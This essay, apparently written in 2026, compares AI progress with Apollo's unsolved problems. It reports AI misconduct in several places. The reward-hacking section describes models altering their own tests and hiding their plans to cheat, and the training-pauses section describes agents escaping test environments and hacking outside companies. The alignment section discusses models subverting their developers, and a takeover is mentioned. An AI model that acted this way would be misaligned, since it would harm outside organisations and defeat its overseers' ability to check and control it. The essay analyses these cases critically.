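| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5% | Claude Opus 5, 30.2% (July 2026); GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

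GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because it played the games with two different harnesses. A harness is the program that shows a model each screen, passes on its moves and controls how much of the game's history it can see. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every model, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing that history. The ARC Prize Foundation published both figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) and treats the lower one as the fair comparison with other models. If Astra finished every level with the standard harness, its score would mean it took about 26% more actions than the human baseline.

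The same model produced both results on the same day, so the 37-point difference came from better record-keeping. Optimists can say that the last third of the score required no new idea about intelligence. Sceptics can answer that OpenAI's engineers designed the record-keeping, and a person playing the games doesn't need engineers to do that. The sceptics are right about what Astra can do by itself, but AGI could include a harness, and the engineers evidently knew how to build a better one here.

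Models took about five years to go from 0% to above 50% on ARC-AGI-1, but less than a year on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. On every version, models that merely had more parameters and data did poorly, and reasoning models later did well. Chollet was therefore right in 2019 that scaling the methods of the time would not be enough, but those who thought ARC would need something very different from an LLM were wrong. These results do not prove that models can now handle any unfamiliar problem, because once a type of puzzle is public, developers can train models on thousands of similar ones.

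### Learning after training ends

Developers freeze a model's parameters when they finish training it. The model can use what a user tells it during a conversation, but it doesn't retain a skill as an employee does after a few months in a job. Hassabis and Sutskever both count continual learning among the missing abilities, and Hendrycks's team gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero on it.

Continued training is the obvious fix, but a neural network that trains on new material tends to lose some of the old, a problem researchers have called catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT tested a version of this fix in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). They had a model read a passage, write its own study notes, train on them, and then answer questions without the passage. It answered 47% correctly, against 33% for a model that had never seen the passage. But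 as the researchers added passages one after another, its performance on the earlier ones fell.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, makes the most fundamental objection. He argues that a system trained to imitate text can't learn through imitation how to keep learning, and needs a different learning algorithm. He also doubts that developers could turn the later stages of LLM training into such an algorithm, though he doesn't claim to have shown that they can't. In the comments on an Astral Codex Ten post, one reader replied that a model's parameters already change every time its developer trains a new version, and that companies freeze them for practical reasons. A business that let its copy learn on the job would have its own version of the model, and would have to start again whenever the developer released a better one.

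Other optimists think models may not need continual learning. Amodei suggested in his February interview that broad training plus a very long context (the text a model can see at once) might provide most of the same benefit. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or roughly 50 hours of reading, which is enough to brief a new colleague fairly thoroughly. Astra's record-keeping on ARC-AGI-3 is an example of this substitute working for the length of a game. Nobody knows whether it would work over a year in a job, partly because there is no agreed test. Researchers have several candidate methods for continual learning, but none has yet worked at the scale of a frontier model. The claim that an idea is missing seems to me strongest for this ability.

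### Learning from a few examples

Sutskever points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours of practice. People also learn language from far less data than models do. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million in 20 years, while Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 50,000 times as much text.

Optimists often reply that evolution did much of people's training in advance. Sutskever accepts this for seeing and moving, which our ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years, but he argues that evolution can't have prepared people for mathematics and programming, which they also learn quickly. He concludes that people have a better learning algorithm. LeCun instead estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as a large LLM has through text, so he thinks children learn from richer data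 rather than less of it.

The BabyLM Challenge tested the language gap directly by having teams train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller et al., 2023) reports that the best entry judged whether English sentences were grammatical about as well as Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens, and did somewhat worse on broader tests of understanding. Large models therefore seem to need much of their data to learn about the world rather than grammar.

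ARC-AGI-3 tests the other half of the question, because its score depends on how many actions a model needs to learn a game. On that measure, models went from very poor to roughly human in six months. But they learn within a single session, after training on vast amounts of data. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten considered a model that retained what it learned but needed a hundred times as many demonstrations as a person. An employer who now shows someone a task five to ten times would have to show the model 500 to 1,000 times, which nobody would put up with. Another reader thought such a system could still upend the economy well before it matched people. That could be true if thousands of copies shared what one of them learned, since an employer would then have to give the demonstrations only once.

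### Original ideas

In the same comments, readers at Astral Codex Ten discussed "hyperpolation". Interpolation fills in points between known examples and extrapolation continues a pattern past them, while hyperpolation moves into a dimension that the examples do not vary along. The argument was that research depends on hyperpolation, LLMs are systematically bad at it, and more scale won't help. Another reader objected that people are bad at it too, so the models' weakness might only show that it is hard. Benson-Tilsen makes a related complaint about LLMs, that they have absorbed most of what people have written but contributed few concepts that others have taken up, while people form new concepts all the time as they learn a subject.

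Hassabis has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Passing would be convincing, but almost every physicist of 1911 would have failed. Results on easier versions are mixed. Models have produced proofs that mathematicians wanted but didn't have, and *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that Claude, working with Levent Alpoge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. But METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed. Proving a stated conjecture may require a great deal of invention, but someone else has already chosen the question and a computer can check the answer. Benson-Tilsen's complaint is about choosing the question, and the evidence on that is still thin.

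### Whether reasoning models were a breakthrough

Each of these arguments depends heavily on how one classifies the reasoning models that began with o1 in September 2024. If training models to reason at length was a new idea, the sceptics were right that scaling needed new ideas, and the field found one fairly quickly. If it was ordinary engineering, the route was known all along, and other apparent gaps may close the same way.

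The results looked like a breakthrough. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. Spending more on the older method did not match this gain. GPT-4.5, the much larger model that OpenAI released in February 2025 without this training, solved about 37% of the same exam. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* argues that developers had entered a new paradigm, because they could now improve performance by using more compute while the model was answering as well as during training.

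The ingredients, though, were old. Reinforcement learning dates back decades. In 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that models did better on hard problems when they wrote out intermediate steps. The same year, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues described in *STaR* a method that has a model write out its reasoning, then trains it on the attempts that reached the right answer. OpenAI published almost nothing about how it made o1, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek matched it within about four months. In its *DeepSeek-R1* paper (January 2025), DeepSeek reported that it had used simple rules to reward a model mainly for correct final answers, and that the model's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71%. The old kind of scaling also still helps. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*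 reports that models with more training do better at any given length of reasoning.

Reasoning models were probably not a conceptual breakthrough in the strict sense, because STaR already existed in 2022 and seems mainly to have needed more money and effort. But it is much easier to see in hindsight that they came from a known method nobody had fully developed. In 2023 researchers knew dozens of methods that had worked a little on small models, and could not calculate which of them would multiply a score by six. Rendezvous in lunar orbit was also missing from NASA's February 1961 plan, but engineers could calculate how much weight it would save before they built anything.

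Someone who applies this strict standard and calls o1 engineering because its ingredients were old might have to say the same about the transformer. Researchers were already using attention, the transformer's main component, in 2014, and its inventors mostly removed the other parts. The last decade would then have had no breakthroughs. Genewein and colleagues provide some support for that view, since they attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes and only a few to breakthroughs like the transformer. However, those gains lower the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, and o1 reached a new level.

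The count matters because people use it to guess how soon the next breakthrough will come. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random at a steady average rate. The table shows the chance of at least one in the next five years, and of at least two in the next ten, for different counts of breakthroughs in the ten years from 2017 to 2026.

| What counts as a breakthrough | Number in ten years | At least one in five years | At least two in ten years |
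|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 1 | 39% | 26% |
| The transformer and reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 63% | 59% |
| Both, plus training chatbots on human feedback (2022) | 3 | 78% | 80% |

These counts are too small to support precise odds, but the direction is clear. Hassabis's estimate that only one or two breakthroughs are needed belongs with the first row, or perhaps the second, because he was talking about breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. The last row's rate is more encouraging, but its standard is generous, and only some of the three breakthroughs it counts are on that scale. Every row also gives the chance that some breakthrough arrives, which may not be the one AGI needs.

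### Waiting for the next paradigm

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the need for a breakthrough should not reassure anyone. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he grants the sceptics that LLMs will never become AGI and asks how large a change AGI would require. He lists the main discoveries behind today's models as neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, human feedback and chatbots in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. Alexander reads LeCun as wanting to keep deep learning but replace the transformer, a change about as large as the transformer itself was.

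Alexander then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a while will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for its successor is another nine. More generally, if T years have passed since the last discovery, the chance of the next one within t years is t/(T + t). The chance of a successor to the transformer within three years is therefore 3/12, or 25%, which is Alexander's figure. For a discovery as large as deep learning, which is 16 years old, he puts the chance at 25% within five years. He notes that this is about when people who expect LLMs to be enough think AGI will arrive.

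He expects a shorter wait because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and because the data centres already exist, so a new method would not be held up by a lack of computing power as the transformer was. He also thinks companies have little reason to look for a new paradigm while scaling LLMs still gets results. If scaling stalls, he predicts that companies will spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have and that progress will then resume where it stopped.

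His formula gives equal weight to long waits, which he mentions only as a heavy tail. It gives a 25% chance that the successor to the transformer takes more than 27 years, and the same chance that the successor to deep learning takes more than 48. His own list includes a 43-year gap, from 1967 to 2010. A forecaster using his method in 1976, nine years into that gap, would have expected the next discovery around 1985. The method would have given a 21% chance of a wait as long as the real one, so the gap doesn't disprove the rule, but it illustrates how often long waits should happen. In a companion post, Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander presents Lindy's Law as a default for cases of real ignorance and asks why scaling laws work at all. He agrees with Evans that theory is lacking, but disagrees about whether that rules out numerical forecasts.

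Some readers doubted that companies would wait for a stall before looking for new methods. Sutskever's company has been looking since 2024, and competition gives the large developers a strong reason to hedge. If so, a short burst of effort after scaling fails might not find much, because capable people have already been searching for years. Alexander could answer that the budgets for this search are still small compared with what companies spend on LLMs.

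The argument that progress would resume at the old rate is more vulnerable. In *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes considers a brain-like method that is useless at first compared with LLMs. He thinks most of the work lies in making it relevant at all, after which it could surpass them with little further research. A commenter replied that developers would probably combine the new method with LLM training, which would make the change more gradual. Transformers began roughly level with the best translation systems and then pulled ahead, as Alexander would predict, but neural networks as a whole trailed rival methods for decades before overtaking them. If the missing idea is like the one Byrnes describes, METR's chart and Epoch's index would not show it coming, because the method would score near zero until shortly before it overtook LLMs.

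## Unsolved Apollo problems and their AI counterparts

Sceptics and optimists disagree about whether AI's open problems need new ideas, and Apollo's history suggests how such problems can turn out. NASA started in 1961 with a list of things it did not know, and it had dealt with all of them by July 1969. It settled some by calculation and others through years of testing, while a few turned out not to be problems once someone investigated them. Several have a fairly close counterpart in AI, though the solutions are often less alike than the problems.

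### Unstable engines and cheating models

The F-1 engine burned about 2.6 tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen every second. Its injector, a metal plate about a metre across, sprayed the two liquids through small holes into the combustion chamber, where the jets collided, broke into droplets and burned. A pressure wave crossing the chamber changes how fast the droplets burn, and if the extra heat arrives where the pressure is already high, the wave grows. In the F-1 these waves circled the chamber about 500 times a second. Engineers call this combustion instability, and it could wreck an engine.

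*Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) reports that engineers ran 44 tests with full-size injectors between January 1959 and May 1960. In 20 of them, combustion became unstable with no outside trigger, and the pressure swings were larger than the average pressure in the chamber.

In October 1962 NASA began an all-out effort called Project First. Over four years its engineers ran about 2,000 full-scale tests and tried 14 patterns of injector holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, metal fins that divide the injector's face into compartments. To test a design, they set off a small explosive charge inside a running engine and timed how long the pressure took to settle. With the initial designs, it never settled. Baffles helped, and so did larger fuel holes, which produced bigger droplets that burned farther from the injector.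 By June 1963 the pressure settled in about 0.2 seconds on average, though it sometimes took more than half a second.

The baffles needed fuel to cool them, which cut the exhaust speed from about 2.56 to 2.47 km/s, slightly below what NASA required. Later changes more than made up for the loss, and the engine qualified for crewed flight in September 1966. According to NASA, 65 F-1 engines then flew on 13 Saturn V rockets without instability.

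Evans was half right when he gave the modelling of pressures in a combustion chamber as an example of what rocket engineers could do and AI researchers can't. The F-1's designers could predict its steady performance, and they chose the shape of the chamber and nozzle with confidence, but they could not predict whether the combustion would be stable. Three decades later, Oefelein and Yang still considered full-scale test data the most reliable guide for designers. So Apollo depended on an engine whose worst problem had no adequate theory, but its engineers had several known things to try and a way to test whether each one worked.

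The closest AI problem is reward hacking. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Today's models do more sophisticated things, such as altering the tests meant to check their code. Developers respond much as the F-1 engineers did. They train a model, look for cheating, change the scoring or the training, and try again, without a theory that predicts which change will work.

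Some AI fixes resemble baffles in that they limit the damage from a fault without removing it. At one stage the baffled F-1 injector became unstable by itself more often than the plain one, but its pressure swings were less than half as large, so it was less likely to damage the engine. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage unrelated work. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the cheating mostly stopped leading to other harmful behavior.

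The match is weaker in other ways. A model can learn to hide what researchers are looking for, which a flame can't do. OpenAI researchers found in March 2025 that a model they penalised for writing down plans to cheat often kept cheating but stopped writing down the plans. The F-1 engineers could test an engine with a harder jolt than they expected in flight, but nobody knows how to build a comparable test for a model. Researchers also can't always agree on how to count the cheating they do find, as METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Once NASA had a stable design, it could keep flying it, while AI developers release a new model every few months and have to look for problems again.

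### Choosing a route after setting out

In May 1961 NASA was not sure how it would land people on the Moon. Hansen (1995) writes in *Enchanted Rendezvous* that Robert Gilruth, who led the agency's human spaceflight group, was "aghast" when he heard Kennedy's speech. Some of his colleagues at the Langley centre were delighted, because they thought they already knew the best way to do it.

Their idea was lunar-orbit rendezvous, in which the main craft stays in orbit around the Moon and only a small lander goes down. William Michael of Langley calculated in early 1960 that this could cut the weight of the mission by half or more. The rocket equation shows why. Landing from lunar orbit and climbing back takes a total change in speed of about 4 km/s. The lander's exhaust speed was about 3.05 km/s, so the ratio of full to empty mass is e^(4/3.05), or 3.7. Every tonne that makes the round trip needs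 about 2.7 tonnes of propellant, before counting the tanks. Apollo's command module, which carried the crew back to Earth, weighed about 5.6 tonnes, so leaving it in orbit saved roughly 15 tonnes of propellant.

Yuri Kondratyuk had worked out the principle in Russia in 1916, and the British scientist H. E. Ross did so again in 1948, but the Langley engineers said they had not heard of either. The obvious objection was that a failed rendezvous would strand the crew about 380,000 km from home. John Houbolt, a Langley engineer, spent much of 1961 and 1962 trying to persuade NASA that the risk was acceptable.

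NASA announced its choice of lunar-orbit rendezvous in July 1962, and *Chariots for Apollo* recounts the dispute that followed. A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee preferred a direct flight with a crew of two. Wiesner and his assistant Nicholas Golovin had found a table in NASA's own papers that gave lunar-orbit rendezvous a higher chance of disaster than the alternatives. Joseph Shea, who managed the comparison for NASA, replied that the table contained an error and that the corrected odds were about equal. When Kennedy visited von Braun's centre in Alabama in September, Wiesner interrupted von Braun's briefing in front of reporters and said, "No, that's no good."

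Shea estimated that more than 700 scientists and engineers had spent a total of a million hours comparing the routes, about eight months of full-time work each. NASA argued that any other choice would take ten months longer and cost perhaps $3 billion more. In late October Webb offered to take the dispute to Kennedy, who was busy with the Cuban missile crisis, and Wiesner dropped the matter. NASA chose a manufacturer for the lander in early November. Rendezvous was still untried. American astronauts first managed it in Earth orbit in December 1965, and first docked with another craft in March 1966.

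AI developers have also ordered years' worth of chips and data centres before settling on a design. Researchers still disagree about whether AGI will come from larger language models, from several cooperating models, as Liao and colleagues propose, or from something like the systems LeCun is building. Some of these options overlap. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a single language model can gain from the software around it.

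But NASA and its critics were choosing between routes that both sides thought would reach the Moon. Lester Lees, the panel member who attacked NASA's choice most openly, agreed that all the routes were technically feasible. The two sides disagreed about weight, cost, dates and the chance of losing a crew, all of which they could estimate, though some estimates were poor. LeCun argues that language models don't lead to AGI at all, and nobody can calculate whether he is right.

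AI developers can change designs more easily than NASA could. After NASA signed the lander contract, changing the route to the Moon would have been extremely expensive. Most kinds of neural network can run in the same data centres, so a company that picked the wrong design would lose time and research effort but keep most of what it had built. Developers can also pursue several designs at once, which NASA did only until 1962.

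### Obstacles that went away

A spacecraft returning from the Moon reaches the atmosphere at about 11 km/s, compared with just under 8 km/s from low orbit, so each kilogram carries about twice as much energy. Max Faget, who led the design of NASA's Mercury capsule, wanted Apollo's to have a similar blunt shape. A blunt body pushes a thick layer of hot air ahead of it, and most of the heat stays in that air. At 11 km/s, though, the air glows, and some theorists predicted that this radiation would overheat a blunt capsule.

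*Chariots for Apollo* reports that experiments by Clarence Syvertson at NASA's Ames centre indicated that the predicted heating would not occur. NASA kept the blunt shape. In 1964 and 1965 it fired instrumented capsules into the atmosphere at about the speed of a spacecraft returning from the Moon, and in November 1967 it tested Apollo's own heat shield at that speed with no crew aboard.

In 1955 the astronomer Thomas Gold argued that fine dust filled the Moon's plains, perhaps to a great depth, and some people feared that a lander would sink into it. Nobody could tell by telescope whether it would. The Soviet probe Luna 9 landed in February 1966 without sinking. The American Surveyor 1 did the same that June, and its feet left prints a few centimetres deep. In 1969 Neil Armstrong reported that his lander's feet had sunk about an inch or two. Gold was right that powder covered the Moon, but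 it was firm enough to stand on.

AI has had two similar scares. The first was that developers would run out of text. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that people had published the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Llama 3 was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of that total. If training sets kept growing at roughly their recent pace, 2.5-fold a year, they would use all the text in 2027. In December 2024 Sutskever told a conference that the data was not growing, because there was only one internet.

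Developers have found a partial substitute for human text in reinforcement learning, where a model generates much of its own training material by practising on problems with checkable answers. The match with re-entry is only partial, because Syvertson's experiments suggested that the predicted heating was not there, while the supply of human text really is limited. This year's AI100 panel still lists a shortage of good data among the field's constraints, and the shortage could matter a great deal in areas where nobody can check answers automatically.

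The second scare was that progress was slowing. In November 2024 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved much less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and that Google and Anthropic had seen similar disappointments. Altman replied that there was no wall. Orion became GPT-4.5, and the reports about it seem to have been accurate. But reasoning models were already doing far better on hard problems, and Epoch's index has kept rising.

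Gold's warning about lunar dust is a good match for this. In both cases, observers correctly described something real but wrongly inferred that it would stop the project, and direct tests showed the mistake fairly soon. This doesn't mean that predicted obstacles usually vanish, since combustion instability did not.

### The fire and the training pauses

On 27 January 1967, a fire in an Apollo capsule killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure, in which many materials burn fiercely, and the crew could not open the inward-opening hatch in time. Investigators never identified the exact spark, but NASA removed the conditions that had made it so deadly. It fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced most of the flammable materials, and used a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen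 in the cabin on the pad. Its engineers then lit fires in a full-size mock-up to see whether they would spread.

Crewed flights stopped for 20 to 21 months, about a fifth of the time between Kennedy's speech and the landing. Uncrewed tests continued, including the first flight of the Saturn V. The next crew flew in October 1968, and Apollo 11 landed nine months later, so NASA still met its deadline. The lander was also running late, so part of the delay would probably have happened without the fire.

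*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that the halt after the Apollo 1 fire was part of the reason Apollo succeeded, and that AI companies should follow the example. The essay oversimplifies the history. It contrasts NASA with a Soviet programme that "did not stop after their failures", but the Soviets also stopped crewed flights for 18 months after Vladimir Komarov died in Soyuz 1 in April 1967. It also claims that NASA never changed a milestone to suit the schedule, but NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon without a lander in December 1968 because the lander wasn't ready. Still, the basic point seems right, since it is hard to imagine NASA landing people on the Moon in 1969 with the capsule design that burned.

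AI's nearest equivalent began in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR investigated and concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scoring program worked, which makes it a case of reward hacking with outside victims. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer. It said that tightening its security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

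Other companies then found similar incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, that Meta's model hacked another company, and that Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused some reinforcement learning by the start of September. The company had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safeguards were followed, as *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes.

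OpenAI paused training again in late September after one of its agents, training in what was supposed to be a closed environment, reached an outside chatbot over the internet. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, within a week of announcing the pause, and later that month said it would train its most capable models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that OpenAI had left a few connections open after July for tasks such as logging, and that its own agents found a weakness in almost every one when it set them to attack the connections. The company has notified more than 100 organisations of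 unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

In November California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that it said showed a "loss of control". On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* quotes Amodei as saying no incident had prompted the delay. He said the delay had freed staff to work on safety and to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

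Blocking the internet is a lot like removing the pure oxygen from the Apollo capsule on the launch pad. In both cases the engineers did not fully understand what had set off the accident, so they removed what had let it spread. But the capsule did not need pure oxygen on the pad, while customers buy AI agents largely for what they can do on the internet. OpenAI can keep a model offline during training, but the model has to go online eventually, and the company will then have to rely on it to behave safely.

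The pauses were also much shorter than NASA's, and they seem to have hurt the companies little so far. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than eight weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, but Epoch included GPT-6.2 Astra among the models it tested on its own work. Apollo's example suggests that a halt need not ruin a schedule. It gives less reason to think that a short halt will fix the cause, since the AI incidents have come from at least four companies and continued after the first repairs.

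### What the system is trying to do

NASA had to steer its rockets, but it never had to work out their goals, because rockets have none. The principles of steering had long been known from Newton's laws, and radar on Earth could measure the spacecraft's course independently of the instruments on board. Mission planners allowed for four course corrections on Apollo 11's way to the Moon, but only one was needed, a three-second burn that changed the spacecraft's speed by about 6 metres a second.

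People who worry about AI have nonetheless often used this part of spaceflight as an analogy. In *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015), Nate Soares of MIRI distinguished keeping a rocket from exploding, choosing where on the Moon to land, and working out how to get there. He called the last task rocket alignment and compared it to the *alignment problem* in AI, which is making a system pursue the aims its makers intend.

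Yudkowsky developed the idea in a 2018 dialogue, "The Rocket Alignment Problem", set in a world with powerful rockets but no calculus or theory of gravity. A mathematician tries to explain to a sceptical friend that pointing a rocket's nose at the Moon and firing the engines will not get it there. Her group studies simplified questions, such as how fast a cannonball would have to travel to keep circling the Earth. When her friend asks why she isn't working on real rockets, she answers that nobody yet knows which way to point any rocket, so better engines won't help.

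A common objection is that people could not reach the Moon until they had calculus and celestial mechanics, so whoever could build the rocket would also be able to steer it. This is less reassuring for AI, because developers have made language models far more capable through scaling and trial and error without gaining a theory of what the models are aiming at.

Another critic, commenting on the dialogue, argued that the rocket builders could launch, see where each rocket went, and fit a curve to the results. This would give them an approximate rule that was good enough, and mathematicians could improve it between flights. The F-1 is decent evidence for this view, since its engineers solved a dangerous problem that way. But this method works only if people can see each miss and survive it. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that basic research rarely produces results in time for the next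 launch. He added that the dialogue was meant only to explain a view about AI, not to argue that the view was true. That is fair, and it limits how much the analogy can support the view.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the comparison with rocketry altogether. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he argues that machine learning works differently from the fields Yudkowsky compares it with. He thinks raising a child is a closer analogy, since parents succeed without treating the child as an adversary whose every weakness they must anticipate. Today's models mostly do what people ask, which gives his view some support, but the year's incidents are evidence against it.

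Yudkowsky has also said that when people build their first rocket, their mistakes are unlikely to make it fly twice as high on half the fuel. Apollo went somewhat better than this suggests, with good surprises as well as bad ones. Lunar-orbit rendezvous roughly halved the weight of the mission, and two of the feared obstacles turned out to be harmless. But the F-1 engine was harder to develop than expected, and the budget was more than three times Low's estimate.

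The AI problem differs from everything on NASA's list in two ways. The first is that it is hard to specify what the system should do, whereas a speed of 11 km/s needs no interpretation. In one of the incidents that Condon describes, OpenAI's agents found public information belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and posted it elsewhere on the internet, though nobody had told them to. Nobody can list every action that an agent should avoid, and even the general goal is vague. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *What is it to solve the alignment problem* that the standard can be "quite hazy", and his own answer includes avoiding a takeover by AI while still getting much of the benefit of superintelligent systems.

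The other difficulty is checking whether a model has the intended aims. A model that behaves well in a test may have them, or it may have learned what the testers want to see. The evaluation tools are also not always independent of the model being tested. The forum essay on Apollo points out that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it, a risk the company acknowledged.

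In September 2026 OpenAI proposed using *safety cases*, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators have long asked for them in industries such as nuclear power. In November OpenAI brought in four outside organisations to assess its models, and it says their work complements its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

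One of the four is Apollo Research, a safety organisation with no connection to NASA, which will put six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Together, these checks would make a useful part of a safety case. Detectability is probably the weakest part, because OpenAI has found that a model can learn to leave its plans out of its written reasoning. The tests also have to be strong enough to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody has a way to measure whether they are.

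NASA's engineers also had trouble with arguments of this kind. Many people working on Mercury dismissed Golovin's statistical reliability estimates as a "numbers game", and in 1962 he and Shea could not agree on the odds of disaster for the same flight. But they were estimating how often parts would fail, and parts do not behave differently because they are being tested, whereas an AI model might.

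| Apollo problem | How and when it ended | Closest AI problem | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion instability in the F-1 | Repeated full-scale testing, 1959–1966 | Reward hacking | Partial: developers also test and patch without a theory, but models can learn to hide the fault |
| How to get to the Moon | NASA chose lunar-orbit rendezvous, July 1962 | Choice between larger models, agent systems and other designs | Partial: both followed the commitment, but NASA could calculate that each route would work |
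| Re-entry heating | Ames experiments, then test flights to 1967 | Shortage of training data | Partial: developers went round a limit that is real |
| Deep lunar dust | Robot landings, 1966 | Reports of a slowdown, 2024 | Good |
| The Apollo 1 fire | Redesign, with crews flying again in October 1968 | Agent incidents and training pauses, 2026 | Partial: similar repairs, but the incidents continue and the models must eventually go online |
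| None | – | Specifying and checking what a system is trying to do | None |

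## AI systems that do AI research

AI developers now give AI systems a growing share of the work of improving AI. In Apollo, each Saturn flight gave NASA's engineers new measurements, but people still had to do the engineering and think of any new ideas the program needed. This difference weakens the common inference that AGI is probably far off if it still requires breakthroughs. Estimates of how long the next breakthrough will take, whether based on Lindy's Law or on counting past breakthroughs, assume that the search will continue roughly as it has. If AI systems can do much of the searching, a forecaster could agree that AGI needs two new ideas and still expect both fairly soon.

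For that to happen, AI systems must be able to find the kind of ideas that are missing, and running more of these systems must speed up the search. The evidence on both points is recent, and much of it comes from the AI companies themselves.

### What the companies measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a frontier model into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research, which is largely deciding what to try. AI took over much of the engineering first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck.

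In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, at AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, where the AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build and deploy the solution itself.

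The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the AL ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to grade AI's work is risky. A lenient grader would inflate the 26%, though leniency seems less likely to explain the whole rise since February. Because the scale has discrete steps, a modest improvement that moves many tasks just past the AL4 threshold also looks like a large one.

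The index records who does the work but doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls it the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. Anthropic itself cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest remaining part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. Suppose the shares were shares of working time. If Claude's 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If Claude also halved the time for the 64% or so at AL3, the gain would be 1/(0.10 + 0.32), or about 2.4 times. The remaining tenth of the work would then take almost a quarter of the time.

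OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the system's successes required human help. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

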